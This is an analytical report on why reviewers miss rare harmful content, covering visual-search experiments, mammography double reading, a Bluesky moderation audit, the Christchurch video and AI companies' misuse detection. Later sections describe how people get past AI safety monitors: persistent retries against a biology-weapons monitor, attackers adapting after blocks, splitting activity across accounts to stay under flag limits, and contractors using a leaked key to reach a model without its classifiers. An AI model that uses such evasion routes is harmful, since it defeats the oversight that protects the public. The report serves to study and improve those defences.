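In theory, higher rewards for rare targets should loosen the criterion for reporting them. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people look for three targets at once, the rarest of which appeared in 5% of displays. Correct answers within one second earned points towards a £25 lottery. One group of 36 earned seven points for the rarest target and one for the most common, while another group of 36 earned two points for any target.

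Unequal rewards narrowed the gap in miss rates between rare and common targets but did not close it. The researchers estimated from statistical models that a typical participant missed about 20% of the rare targets with unequal rewards and 24% with equal ones. Misses of the most common target rose from about 8% with equal rewards to 10% with unequal ones, so part of the narrowing came from participants neglecting the target that paid least. People found the rare target faster with unequal rewards, which suggests they changed their priorities rather than searched for longer. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the earlier studies of rewards they cite contradict one another.

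A platform can pay reviewers for catching violations only when it knows which items break the rules. In practice it would have to reward them for catching planted violations or for flags that a colleague later confirmed. A bonus for flags with no penalty for false alarms would encourage reviewers to flag almost everything.

### Selecting the reviewers

People differ so much in how well they find rare targets that selecting reviewers for this ability might reduce misses more than changing the task would. Peltier and Becker's *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them.

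Peltier and Becker had 141 students search displays, 10% of which contained a target. They also measured the students' visual memory, sustained attention, control of attention and personality, and gave them a short search in which half the displays had a target. Together, the best predictors explained just over half of the variation in accuracy when targets were rare. Students who did well found more targets without raising more false alarms, and they searched longer before giving up.

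Performance on the short search provided most of the predictive power. Its correlation with accuracy on rare targets was 0.67, which by itself accounts for about 45% of the variation. This is useful because a test with many targets takes only a few minutes. But both searches used the same letters in the same session, and the researchers did not check their predictions on new people or on professionals. A similar test for moderators would use real posts, half of them violations. Moderators would miss a smaller share of violations on this test than on the job, but it might still rank them roughly correctly.

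Radiologists also vary in how much they catch. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* covered eight radiologists, and two breast specialists made 25 of the 37 detections that depended on a second reader.

### What a second reader adds

Adding a second reader is the remedy with the most evidence from professionals working where fewer than 1% of cases are positive. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two radiologists read each of 99,013 mammograms, the second without knowing the first one's decision. The first reader found 616 cancers and raised 2,312 false alarms. The second added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms, or between six and seven false alarms for each extra cancer. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, which covered 28,636 women, a second reader raised the number of cancers found from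 137 to 148 and added 33 false alarms.

These gains are real but much smaller than they would be if readers' errors were independent. Among the eight radiologists, recall rose from 63.9% with one reader to 68.6% with two. If their misses had been independent, it would have reached 87%. Some of the remaining cancers were probably invisible on the images. By the signal detection formulas, d′ rose from about 2.8 to 2.9, so pairs were slightly better than single readers at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

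*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* distinguishes misses that happen by chance from those that happen because something about the target makes it hard to find. A second look often corrects chance misses but tends to fail when the target is hard to find. Suppose one reviewer misses 30% of violations, and a third of those are so well disguised that everyone misses them. A second reviewer would reduce the misses to about 14%, rather than the 9% expected if all misses were due to chance, and most of the remaining misses would be disguised content.

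### The same remedies in a flagged queue

These trials used letters, X-rays, scans and identity documents, so applying their results to posts is mostly inference. Planting known violations in the review queue is the most direct application. In the earlier example, a filter flagged 10,094 items, 95 of them harmful. Adding about 1,000 old violations would raise the prevalence from 1% to 10% and give reviewers about 10% more to read. If their miss rate then fell from 30% to 16%, as it did between those prevalences when people searched for tools, the platform would remove about 13 more harmful items. If reviewers' ability to tell harmful items from harmless ones stayed the same (a d′ of 2), it would also remove about 900 more harmless items. A platform might accept those extra removals to catch threats to life, but probably not to catch insults.

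Probes for one letter did not reduce misses of the other, so planted items would have to cover each kind of harm and would probably not help with new forms of evasion. Each planted post would need a plausible account and history, and the software would have to stop a reviewer's decision on it from triggering a real ban or a call to the police. Planted posts would also add to the disturbing material that moderators see.

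Planting known violations may be more useful for measuring misses than for reducing them. If a reviewer misses 30 of 100 planted violations, the reviewer's true miss rate for violations of that kind is probably between 21% and 40%. The same method would work for people who label samples of the content the filter passed, where real violations are too rare to measure how many the labellers miss.

A blind second review needs no planted material. If it increased detections by 13%, as in the larger mammography study, the service in the example would stop about 75 harmful items instead of 66.5. Sending the second reviewer only the items the first released would save some reading, but only 0.3% of those items would be harmful, a third of the prevalence the first reviewer faced. Google's simulation with comments provides some evidence from content moderation that checking disagreements could correct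 many decisions, but its second judge was a language model, not a person.

Platforms already rank items so that reviewers see likely violations first, but Pinterest's productivity figures do not show whether reviewers missed a smaller share of the violations they saw. Ranking also makes violations rarer in the rest of the queue. If the top 1,000 items held 70 of the 95 harmful ones, fewer than three in a thousand of the remaining items would be harmful, and some of those harmful items would be well disguised. A team could imitate the bursts with real violations by mixing batches from the top of the ranking into the work of people who review the bottom. It could also give each reviewer fewer kinds of harm to look for. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when they divided the target types among themselves.

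## Audits of moderation on social platforms

Outsiders can rarely measure how much harmful content a platform misses, because most platforms keep their moderation decisions private. Bluesky, a social network with about 41 million users, is an exception because its posts and a log of the labels its moderation service attaches to them are public. Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app hides the post, puts a warning in front of it or shows it as usual. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, published in September 2026, researchers collected the posts behind 10.6 million labels from 2025 and made their own judgments on samples of posts.

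### Inferring human work from delays

Bluesky's log does not record whether a person or a program applied a label, so the researchers took delays of seconds as a sign of software and delays of hours or days as a sign of people. They report the median delay for the "porn" label as 7.1 seconds in one passage and 5.5 seconds in another. The median for "rude" was 8.4 days.

Figures from Bluesky (2026) on how often people applied each label by hand mostly support the inference. The last column gives the share of labelled posts that the researchers also judged to be harmful:

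| Label | Median delay | Applied by hand | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 5.5–7.1 seconds | 1% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 8% | 92% |
| Nudity | 8.1 seconds | 18% | 94% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 100% | 89% |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 100% | 67% |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 100% | 51% |
| Sexual-figurative | 10.8 days | 0% | 96% |

The exception is "sexual-figurative", a label for drawings and other art with sexual themes. It took nearly 11 days to appear, although Bluesky lists no manual use of it. According to an earlier Bluesky report, this label mostly followed appeals from users whose art the software had misclassified, so people were involved.

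The delays, such as the 10.8 days for a threat, include the time before anyone reported the post and the time the report spent in a queue, so they don't measure how long moderators spend on a post. By the end of a delay that long, most of the people who will ever see the post have probably seen it.

### Precision and recall on Bluesky

To estimate precision, the researchers sampled 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 for each of nine kinds of harm. Two researchers judged whether each post was harmful under Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 83.7% of the posts harmful. This figure understates the overall precision of Bluesky's labels, because porn accounts for about 70% of the labels but only a ninth of the sample. Weighting each kind of harm by its real frequency gives a precision of about 95%.

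Recall was much lower. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers found 27 harmful ones, and Bluesky had labelled six of them, a recall of 22.2%. All six were among the ten posts showing kinds of harm that Bluesky labels mainly by software. It had labelled none of the other 17, which showed kinds that it leaves mainly to people, such as rudeness and threats.

These figures are rough because the sample contained few harmful posts. The 95% confidence interval for overall recall runs from about 11% to 41%, and a result of none out of 17 is compatible with a true recall of up to 16%. The sample also seems to have contained unusually few labelled posts, with only six in 1,000 compared with about 1% of all the posts the researchers collected. Adjusting for that would raise overall recall to about a third.

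Bluesky's totals suggest that recall really is very low for the harms that people label. Its users wrote 1.41 billion posts in 2025. If 17 in every 1,000 were harmful in these ways, there were about 24 million such posts. Bluesky applied about 520,000 labels of these kinds, enough to cover about 2% of them.

According to the study, moderators usually see only what users report or software flags, so most of the 17 posts may never have reached them. Moderators probably did not read the posts and decide to leave them alone. Users sent Bluesky 9.97 million reports in 2025, but only about 3% of users reported anything.

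Reports may also become less useful as platforms make harmful content less visible. In October 2025 Bluesky began testing software that hides toxic replies behind an extra click, and daily reports of antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%. Users presumably saw fewer of these replies, but the replies stayed on the site and moderators heard about fewer of them.

The audit's main weakness is the judges' standards. The judges were the paper's authors, not trained moderators, and they read each post without the conversation around it. The missing context matters most for rudeness, since 97% of the posts they classed as rude were replies. They agreed with Bluesky on 71.5% of labelled replies and 90.9% of other labelled posts, so some apparent false alarms may be posts that Bluesky's moderators understood better. Since the judges accepted only half of Bluesky's "rude" labels, Bluesky's moderators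 might also disagree with them about some of the 17 posts they called harmful.

The authors were also looking for rare posts, with a prevalence of 2.7%, and may have missed some harmful ones themselves. If so, Bluesky's recall is even lower than they estimated. The first two judges agreed on 91% of the 2,000 posts, but this does little to rule out missed posts, because people who read the same sparse sample tend to miss the same items.

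### Harmful images just below the cut-off

The researchers also examined why Bluesky's software misses harmful images. Bluesky sends every image to a commercial classifier made by Hive, which scores it on 128 visual categories. A second program turns 16 of those scores into labels by fixed rules. One rule applies the self-harm label when the relevant score is 0.96 or higher.

The researchers took 336 posts with a labelled image and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. They ran these unlabelled posts through a public version of Bluesky's rules, which may differ from the version now in use. Of the 289 that passed, they judged 36 to be harmful. In 22 of the harmful posts, a relevant score was at least 0.55 but below the cut-off. In the other 14, the high scores were in categories that the rules ignore.

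A platform could set a second, lower cut-off and send images that score between the two, like the 22, to reviewers. The extra work for reviewers would depend on how many harmless images score in the same range, which the researchers did not report.

### What platforms disclose about errors

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish error rates, but mainly for their software. The reporting template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Information on the accuracy of human reviewers is optional. The largest platforms first used the template to report on the second half of 2025, and the first round of reports was due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced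 clarity* (2026).

It is unclear how a platform should calculate recall for removed content, because recall depends on the harmful content that the software left up. Each platform describes its own method in the template, so two platforms could report the same recall and mean different things by it.

The template also has a field for how many decisions platforms reversed after complaints. Most appeals come from people whose own content a platform restricted. On Bluesky, where people review every appeal, most appeals concern automated labels, so they mainly reveal the software's false alarms. But the EU template has a separate line for complaints from users who reported content that the platform then left up. Reversals of those decisions are the closest figure in the reports to a count of reviewers' misses, though they cover only content that someone noticed, reported and then complained about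 again.

Meta publishes the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put this share above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and by mid-2026 Meta reported about 92% for Instagram. The figures combine removals by people and by software, so they don't measure the reviewers' accuracy separately.

Meta reports prevalence for the content it leaves up. Violent and graphic material made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Readers can't calculate recall from this figure and the number of removals, because Meta counts prevalence in views and removals in pieces of content.

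Changes in measurement also make the trend hard to interpret. Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. But Meta had announced in March that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence, so part of the fall may come from the new method.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes an internal Meta system that compares several reviewers' decisions to estimate how often reviewers classify violating and harmless content correctly. Meta's precision and prevalence figures don't include these estimates. Even if Meta published them, they would cover only items that reviewers had seen.

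To establish a miss rate for the content it lets through, a platform would need to have careful judges label a random sample of that content, then publish the number of violations they found alongside the number the platform had caught, in the same units. The Bluesky researchers came close to doing this from outside the platform, using 27 harmful posts.

### Comparisons of moderators with language models

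In March 2026 Meta reported that, in tests, new AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If both reviewed the same content, the human reviewers missed more than half of the violations, because the AI could have caught at most 100% of them.

By November the average advantage looked much smaller. Dupré quotes Meta as saying that its systems find 10% more violations than people and make 13% fewer mistakes. By the same reasoning, the people found at most 91% of the violations in those tests. The reviewers' actual recall could be well below both this limit and the earlier one.

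Meta has not said how it chose the test items or who decided the right answers. If the AI scanned more content than the reviewers received, its advantage may come from wider coverage rather than better judgment. Meta also has a financial interest in the result. Some of its staff told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English.

Another of Meta's systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught before, which is direct evidence that harmful content was getting past review. The miss rate cannot be calculated without the total number of such attempts.

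### Cuts in moderator numbers

Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers in 2019. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), Meta planned in March to cut back on the outside companies that supply moderators. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June.

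TikTok is making similar cuts. In July it laid off trust and safety staff for the second year running, according to *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) described layoffs of hundreds of TikTok and Meta workers in Ireland and Spain. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported that in November, dismissed TikTok moderators were contesting their replacement by AI.

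With fewer moderators, platforms can review fewer flagged and reported items by hand. The direct effect on content that the filters let through is probably small, because moderators read very little of it even before the cuts. The larger risk may be to the work of finding a harmful post and then blocking its copies, since someone still has to notice the first one.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Rosen (2019), then a vice president at Facebook, wrote in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the company's filter did not flag the broadcast and that no viewer reported it while it was live. The broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views in that time.

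The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook gave priority to reports about recently ended broadcasts only if the user had chosen suicide as the reason, and this user had chosen something else. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, after about 4,000 views. By then, someone had posted a link to a copy on another site.

Rosen gave two reasons why the filter had missed the video. The first is that a classifier needs many thousands of examples to learn from, and such attacks are rare. The second, which amounts to the low-prevalence problem, is that video games can look like such attacks. If the filter flagged thousands of game broadcasts, reviewers "could miss the important real-world videos".

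Once staff knew about the video, software could do most of the work of removing copies. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) explains that the company made a hash of the original, a code calculated from the video. This type of hash changes little when the picture changes little. The software calculated a hash for each new upload and removed videos that closely matched the original.

In the first 24 hours after the Christchurch mosque shootings in March 2019, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the attack video at upload, about 80% of those it found, and removed about 300,000 more after users had posted them. The software probably caught a smaller share of all copies, because the total excludes those that nobody found.

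Matching also saved reviewers a lot of work. A reviewer making 700 to 2,000 decisions a day would have needed about 750 to 2,100 working days to judge all 1.5 million copies. Software automatically blocked 1.2 million of them. The remaining 300,000 would have taken at most 150 to 430 days, and software probably found many of those too.

### Altered copies and coded language

Many of the 300,000 copies got through because they no longer looked enough like the original. Some users worked together to upload edited versions designed to defeat the software. Others changed the picture without meaning to, for example by filming a television screen with a phone. The filter treats an altered copy like a harmless upload, so it never enters the flagged queue. It stays up until a user reports it, an investigator finds it or the platform improves its filter.

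Facebook eventually found and blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions. There were about 1.5 million copies in total, so each version averaged somewhat under 1,900 copies. A person who recognises a new version can therefore do far more good by adding its fingerprint to the list than by removing a single post. Facebook also began to match soundtracks, which caught versions in which only the picture had changed.

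Fingerprints have narrower uses than classifiers. They can be made from a single example, but they detect only copies of it, so the Christchurch fingerprints could not have detected another attacker's live broadcast. They can also multiply a reviewer's mistake, because if the reviewer wrongly condemns a video, the software removes every copy. That was less of a danger with the Christchurch video because Facebook had banned all versions, even excerpts in news reports, so copies could be removed regardless of why someone had shared them. For most material the context matters, and a person may need to check a match.

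Text is harder to fingerprint because users can express the same idea in new words. A reviewer who finds a coded phrase can add it to a list of blocked terms or label examples to train the next version of the classifier. Blocking the phrase works immediately but may also block innocent uses, and users can easily invent another phrase. Training the classifier may catch related wording, but it needs more examples and takes longer.

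In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested how well five commercial filters handle coded hate speech, using four sets of text and more than five million queries. All five missed too much hate speech that avoided slurs and obvious references to a group. They also flagged too many harmless posts that mentioned such groups, including posts that argued against hatred.

Human review is less effective when filters flag harmless posts, which take up room in the flagged queue and make violations rarer there, and when they let coded hate through. The newest filters may do better, since Meta says its systems now recognise fast-changing code words in far more languages than before. But users can keep changing their wording until something gets through.

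### Reading everything the filter passed

A platform might try to find harmful items that evaded the filter by having people read everything it passed. In the earlier example of a million items, the filter passed 989,906, of which five were harmful. At 700 to 2,000 decisions per reviewer per day, reading them all would take roughly 500 to 1,400 reviewer-days, or 100 to 280 reviewer-days for each harmful item, even if the reviewers missed none.

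Users of Bluesky, a small platform by industry standards, wrote about 3.9 million posts a day in 2025. Reading each post once would require between 1,900 and 5,500 reviewers working every day. Makhijani and colleagues write that the largest platforms handle billions of posts a day. Facebook's 15,000 reviewers in 2019, working every day at the same pace, could have read between 1% and 3% of one billion posts. If they had chosen posts at random, they would have come across the same percentage of the evasions.

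When harmful items score just below the filter's cut-off, lowering the cut-off finds them with much less reviewer time than checking the items the filter passed. In the million-item example, raising recall from 90% to 95% added about 6,400 items to the queue, five of them harmful. That is about one or two reviewer-days per harmful item, compared with at least 100 among the passed items. But a lower cut-off does little to catch a well-disguised post that scores no higher than harmless ones.

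### How cut-offs use up reviewers' time

A lower cut-off also makes everything else in the queue wait longer. Makhijani and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, built a computer simulation to predict such effects. It replays past cases, each of which began when a user reported something or a classifier flagged it. It also uses reviewers' schedules, the languages and topics they can handle, and the time each case took. The researchers could change a cut-off, the number of reviewers or the order of work and see what happened to the queue.

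In one scenario, reviewers in Texas took on an additional queue, which increased their work from 1,601 hours to 1,653, out of 1,660 available. This 3% increase raised the average time between a job's arrival and a decision from 189 seconds to 1,343, about seven times as long. Jobs arrive unevenly, so a team needs spare time to clear the backlog from busy periods, and the additional queue reduced this team's spare time from 59 hours to seven.

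Lowering a cut-off could have the same effect. At their usual pace, moderators could make about 4,500 to 13,000 decisions in those 52 extra hours. A platform whose reviewers are already busy 96% of the time therefore can't send them many more doubtful posts without delaying urgent cases, hiring people or removing other work from the queue.

Facebook also used the simulation to decide how much content to have people check. The rule depended on the type of content, its views and its classifier score. In a case study of severe violations, fewer wrong classifications remained as people checked a larger share of the content. The published curves show only the direction of this effect because the company concealed the values.

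The order of work matters too. One formula that the researchers tested set a post's priority, s, as

s = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are a classifier's estimates of how likely the post is to concern civic affairs, health and COVID-19, respectively, and the weights w set how much each topic counts. Higher weights led reviewers to cover more of the widely seen posts on those topics but fewer widely seen posts overall. At a weight of 4, the platform got at least half of the possible gain on the chosen topics, with a modest loss elsewhere.

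The simulation's main measures are waiting times, workload, the number of jobs completed and the estimated value of reviewing them. They don't include how often reviewers miss violations, which may increase when a lower cut-off makes violations rarer in the queue. A platform that relied only on these measures might therefore overestimate the benefit of lowering the cut-off.

A formula based on predicted views also gives little priority to dangerous content with a small audience. Facebook had separate rules that moved reported live videos up the review queue. Without them, a broadcast with fewer than 200 views could have waited behind thousands of popular but harmless posts, even if the filter had flagged it.

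## Records of human escalation at AI companies

Researchers could check Bluesky's labels because its posts are public, but chatbot conversations are private. Most of what outsiders know about how people review them comes from the companies' own documents, along with some news reports and lawsuits.

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, a document on their abilities, risks and safeguards, is an early example. OpenAI had built an automated monitor to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers spent about 1,000 hours producing unsafe conversations, and the monitor would have blocked 98.7% of them. OpenAI noted that this test did not cover people who try a new approach after being blocked, and said the company relied partly on human monitoring to deal with them.

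If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, someone who made 50 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why persistence matters. Human monitors can help here because dozens of blocked questions from the same account, unlike a single one, give them a reason to look at everything that person has asked.

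### How a conversation reaches a person

In a summary of its safety practices, OpenAI (2025) says that its classifiers check text, images and audio in real time, and that trained staff then review what the classifiers flag. For child sexual exploitation, OpenAI states that expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". These experts therefore can't catch abuse that the classifiers miss.

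Most cases end with action against the account. In November 2026 OpenAI added a milder step for people who try to find child abuse material through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI shows the user a warning and an offer of help, deletes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

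People can't have closely examined most of the accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026. It banned 11.4 million, or about 63,000 a day. At ten minutes per account, reading their histories would take about 1,300 reviewers working every day. Software probably closed most of the accounts, and many may have been fakes that needed no careful reading.

Some business customers don't let Anthropic keep their conversations, which makes it hard for its staff to notice misuse that builds up over many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool for these customers that entered public testing in November. The tool flags patterns of such misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's cloud storage. An investigator at Anthropic would presumably still need the customer's help to read them.

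### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a cheaper way to decide which conversations deserve attention. Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding. Software adds a short instruction asking Claude to record whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and to give a one-sentence reason.

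The method requires little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and still holds it in memory. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) put the increase at under 2% in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作* (2026). Having a separate model reread the conversation can take nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Larger models did better, with the share ranging from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. When the researchers left all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data, Claude still recognised most conversations of the omitted kind. This is encouraging for new kinds of misuse, but a new subject is easier to recognise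 than a familiar one that someone has deliberately disguised.

The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, not recall across all harmful conversations. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of truly harmful conversations and self-assessment catches 78% of those. The true recall of self-assessment is then between 62%, if it misses everything the stronger classifier misses, and 82%, if it catches all of those conversations. The lower figure may be closer, because Anthropic trained Claude on assessments written by a more capable Claude model, and the two could easily miss the same conversations.

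The misuse that self-assessment has found is better evidence that it adds something. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. In one case, 凤凰网 reported, it led Anthropic to more than 100,000 serious child abuse violations by a single customer, which the company reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. In September it exposed a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams.

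Anthropic runs self-assessment in the background, where it silently raises flags instead of blocking answers. In a test of blocking, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because each block showed them that they needed to try something else. Silent flags don't give attackers this feedback, but Claude may already have given a harmful answer by the time anyone reads the flag.

### What a 1% false-positive rate means for reviewers

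A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it applies to every harmless conversation. The table shows what self-assessment would flag in a million conversations, taking the stronger classifier's verdicts as correct:

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
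| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

In the middle row, reviewers spending ten minutes on each flagged conversation would need about 220 working days to clear the queue. A large chatbot service handles far more than a million conversations, so nobody could read every flag. Reviewers who tried would find few real targets among the flags, and people miss targets more often when they are rare.

Anthropic groups flags by organisation every night and sends its safety team the accounts that drew several high-priority flags in one day. Grouping removes many false positives. If a harmless user has 20 conversations in a day, and each has an independent 1% chance of a flag, the chance of three or more flags is about one in a thousand. A user with 20 harmful conversations, each with a 78% chance of a flag, is almost certain to get at least three.

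Flags on the same account are not fully independent, because a security researcher or a crime novelist may trigger the same mistake every day. At a 1% error rate, a company with 10,000 harmless conversations would collect about 100 false flags, so the software has to allow for an account's size. People who split their activity between many small accounts could stay below any limit on flags per account, unless investigators link the accounts in some other way.

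The priority score can also hide misuse, because Claude gives a low priority to requests that look innocent, including well-disguised harmful ones. If reviewers see Claude's one-sentence reason before they read the conversation, they get advice much like the single suggestion that misled many participants in Sekwenz's experiment.

### How investigators follow a campaign

An investigator at Anthropic starts with one suspicious account and tries to find out who is behind it, how they work and what else they have done. The company then bans the accounts involved and uses the findings to improve its classifiers and policies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, scams, propaganda and biological misuse. The company chose the most notable and novel cases, so these cases do not indicate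 how often investigators succeed.

Several of the cases show why reviewers struggle to judge conversations in isolation. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding ransoms, stole the keys that businesses use to access AI models. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A reviewer who checked only who owned the account would have seen a legitimate business.

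Investigators also can no longer rely on technical skill to tell a state-sponsored group from a lone criminal, because AI now supplies much of that skill. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and that automated safeguards and investigators had together identified. The most dangerous users differed from the rest in how they coordinated the steps of an attack, which a single conversation seldom reveals.

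Some attackers also move faster than people can review. In one case, an attacker used a single stolen login token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If software groups flags overnight, the safety team would not see them until after such an attack had finished. Investigators can still stop the next attack, and Anthropic shares what it learns with the authorities and other companies.

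A Russian espionage operation used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. People trying to get past a chatbot's filter could automate their attempts in a similar way, so an investigator who spends weeks improving one classifier may gain only a short advantage over them.

Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. To explain why no known cyber operations used these models, Anthropic points to safeguards that limit what they will do. Those safeguards may be the main reason, but there would also be no known cases if some users had evaded detection.

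### Eleven months without filters or records

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some conversations had bypassed both its filters and its reviewers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what happened on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers.

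From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so nothing from this traffic reached reviewers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled people with dangerous intentions.

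After Anthropic discovered the gap, it had the model Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations contained information with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.

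The conclusion is probably right for the 62 transcripts, but the evidence on the red-teaming ones is thinner. Anthropic admitted that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with a vendor, most likely as a red-teamer, and that person's dangerous questions would have looked like part of the work. Staff left about 348 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts unread. They found nothing concerning in a random sample of 30, but at 95% confidence, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning. One person could have read the rest in a few weeks at most, although they might not have been able to tell from the text alone why someone had asked.

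The review also depended on Claude Sonnet 5's recall. Without a sample of unflagged transcripts, human readers could not have discovered what the model missed. Still, an automated search was the only practical way to cover 133 million exchanges, and it worked only because Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts.

In April 2026, a tip from outside the company revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. After the earlier gap was discovered, the company concluded that other, similar problems were more likely to exist, and it raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low"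 to "low".

### Precision in live use

Companies disclose more about their classifiers than about the human reviewers behind them. In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on how a model works and how well it performs, for a new classifier. The classifier is meant to find child sexual abuse images that nobody has identified before, which fingerprint matching can't catch.

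ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says the card explains why precision can look very different on real traffic than on a test set. Prevalence alone can account for most of the difference, because abusive images are usually far rarer among real uploads than in a test set.

OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. That would make a flagged image almost twice as likely to be abusive. Reviewers would have fewer innocent images to look through, and the higher share of abusive images might also help them miss fewer of those. But the estimate does not cover abusive images that both tools miss.

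Results varied considerably among the companies that tried the classifier early. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two figures are hard to compare because the companies have different users and a ban requires more than a confirmed image.

Precision measured by reviewers' decisions also reflects the reviewers' mistakes, because an abusive image they miss is counted as a false alarm by the classifier. If fal's reviewers wrongly dismissed one in ten of the abusive images flagged and confirmed no harmless ones, the classifier's true precision on those flags would be 80%.

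OpenAI requires human review as a condition of using the tool. According to ROOST, whose free software Coop provides review queues, an organisation gets access only if it has a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Human review protects people from being automatically accused of a serious crime, but it can't help children in images that the classifier doesn't flag.

The card shows that those misses are uneven across racial groups. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other groups, so it missed 2.5 to 4 times as large a share. Reviewers who see only flagged images would pass this disparity on even if they made no mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI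 with disclosing it, and note that other companies publish no such cards, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish a miss rate for its human reviewers. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page collects test results for models and safeguards, and Anthropic publishes the number of bans and successful appeals. A company could estimate its reviewers' miss rate by planting violations among the cases they review, or by having independent experts reread a random sample of dismissed cases. This is much easier than measuring what a classifier misses, because the company already has a record of every case its reviewers saw. It could publish the result without revealing anything about particular users or how to evade the filter.

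### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations in June 2025. Over several days, the attacker had described scenarios involving gun violence.
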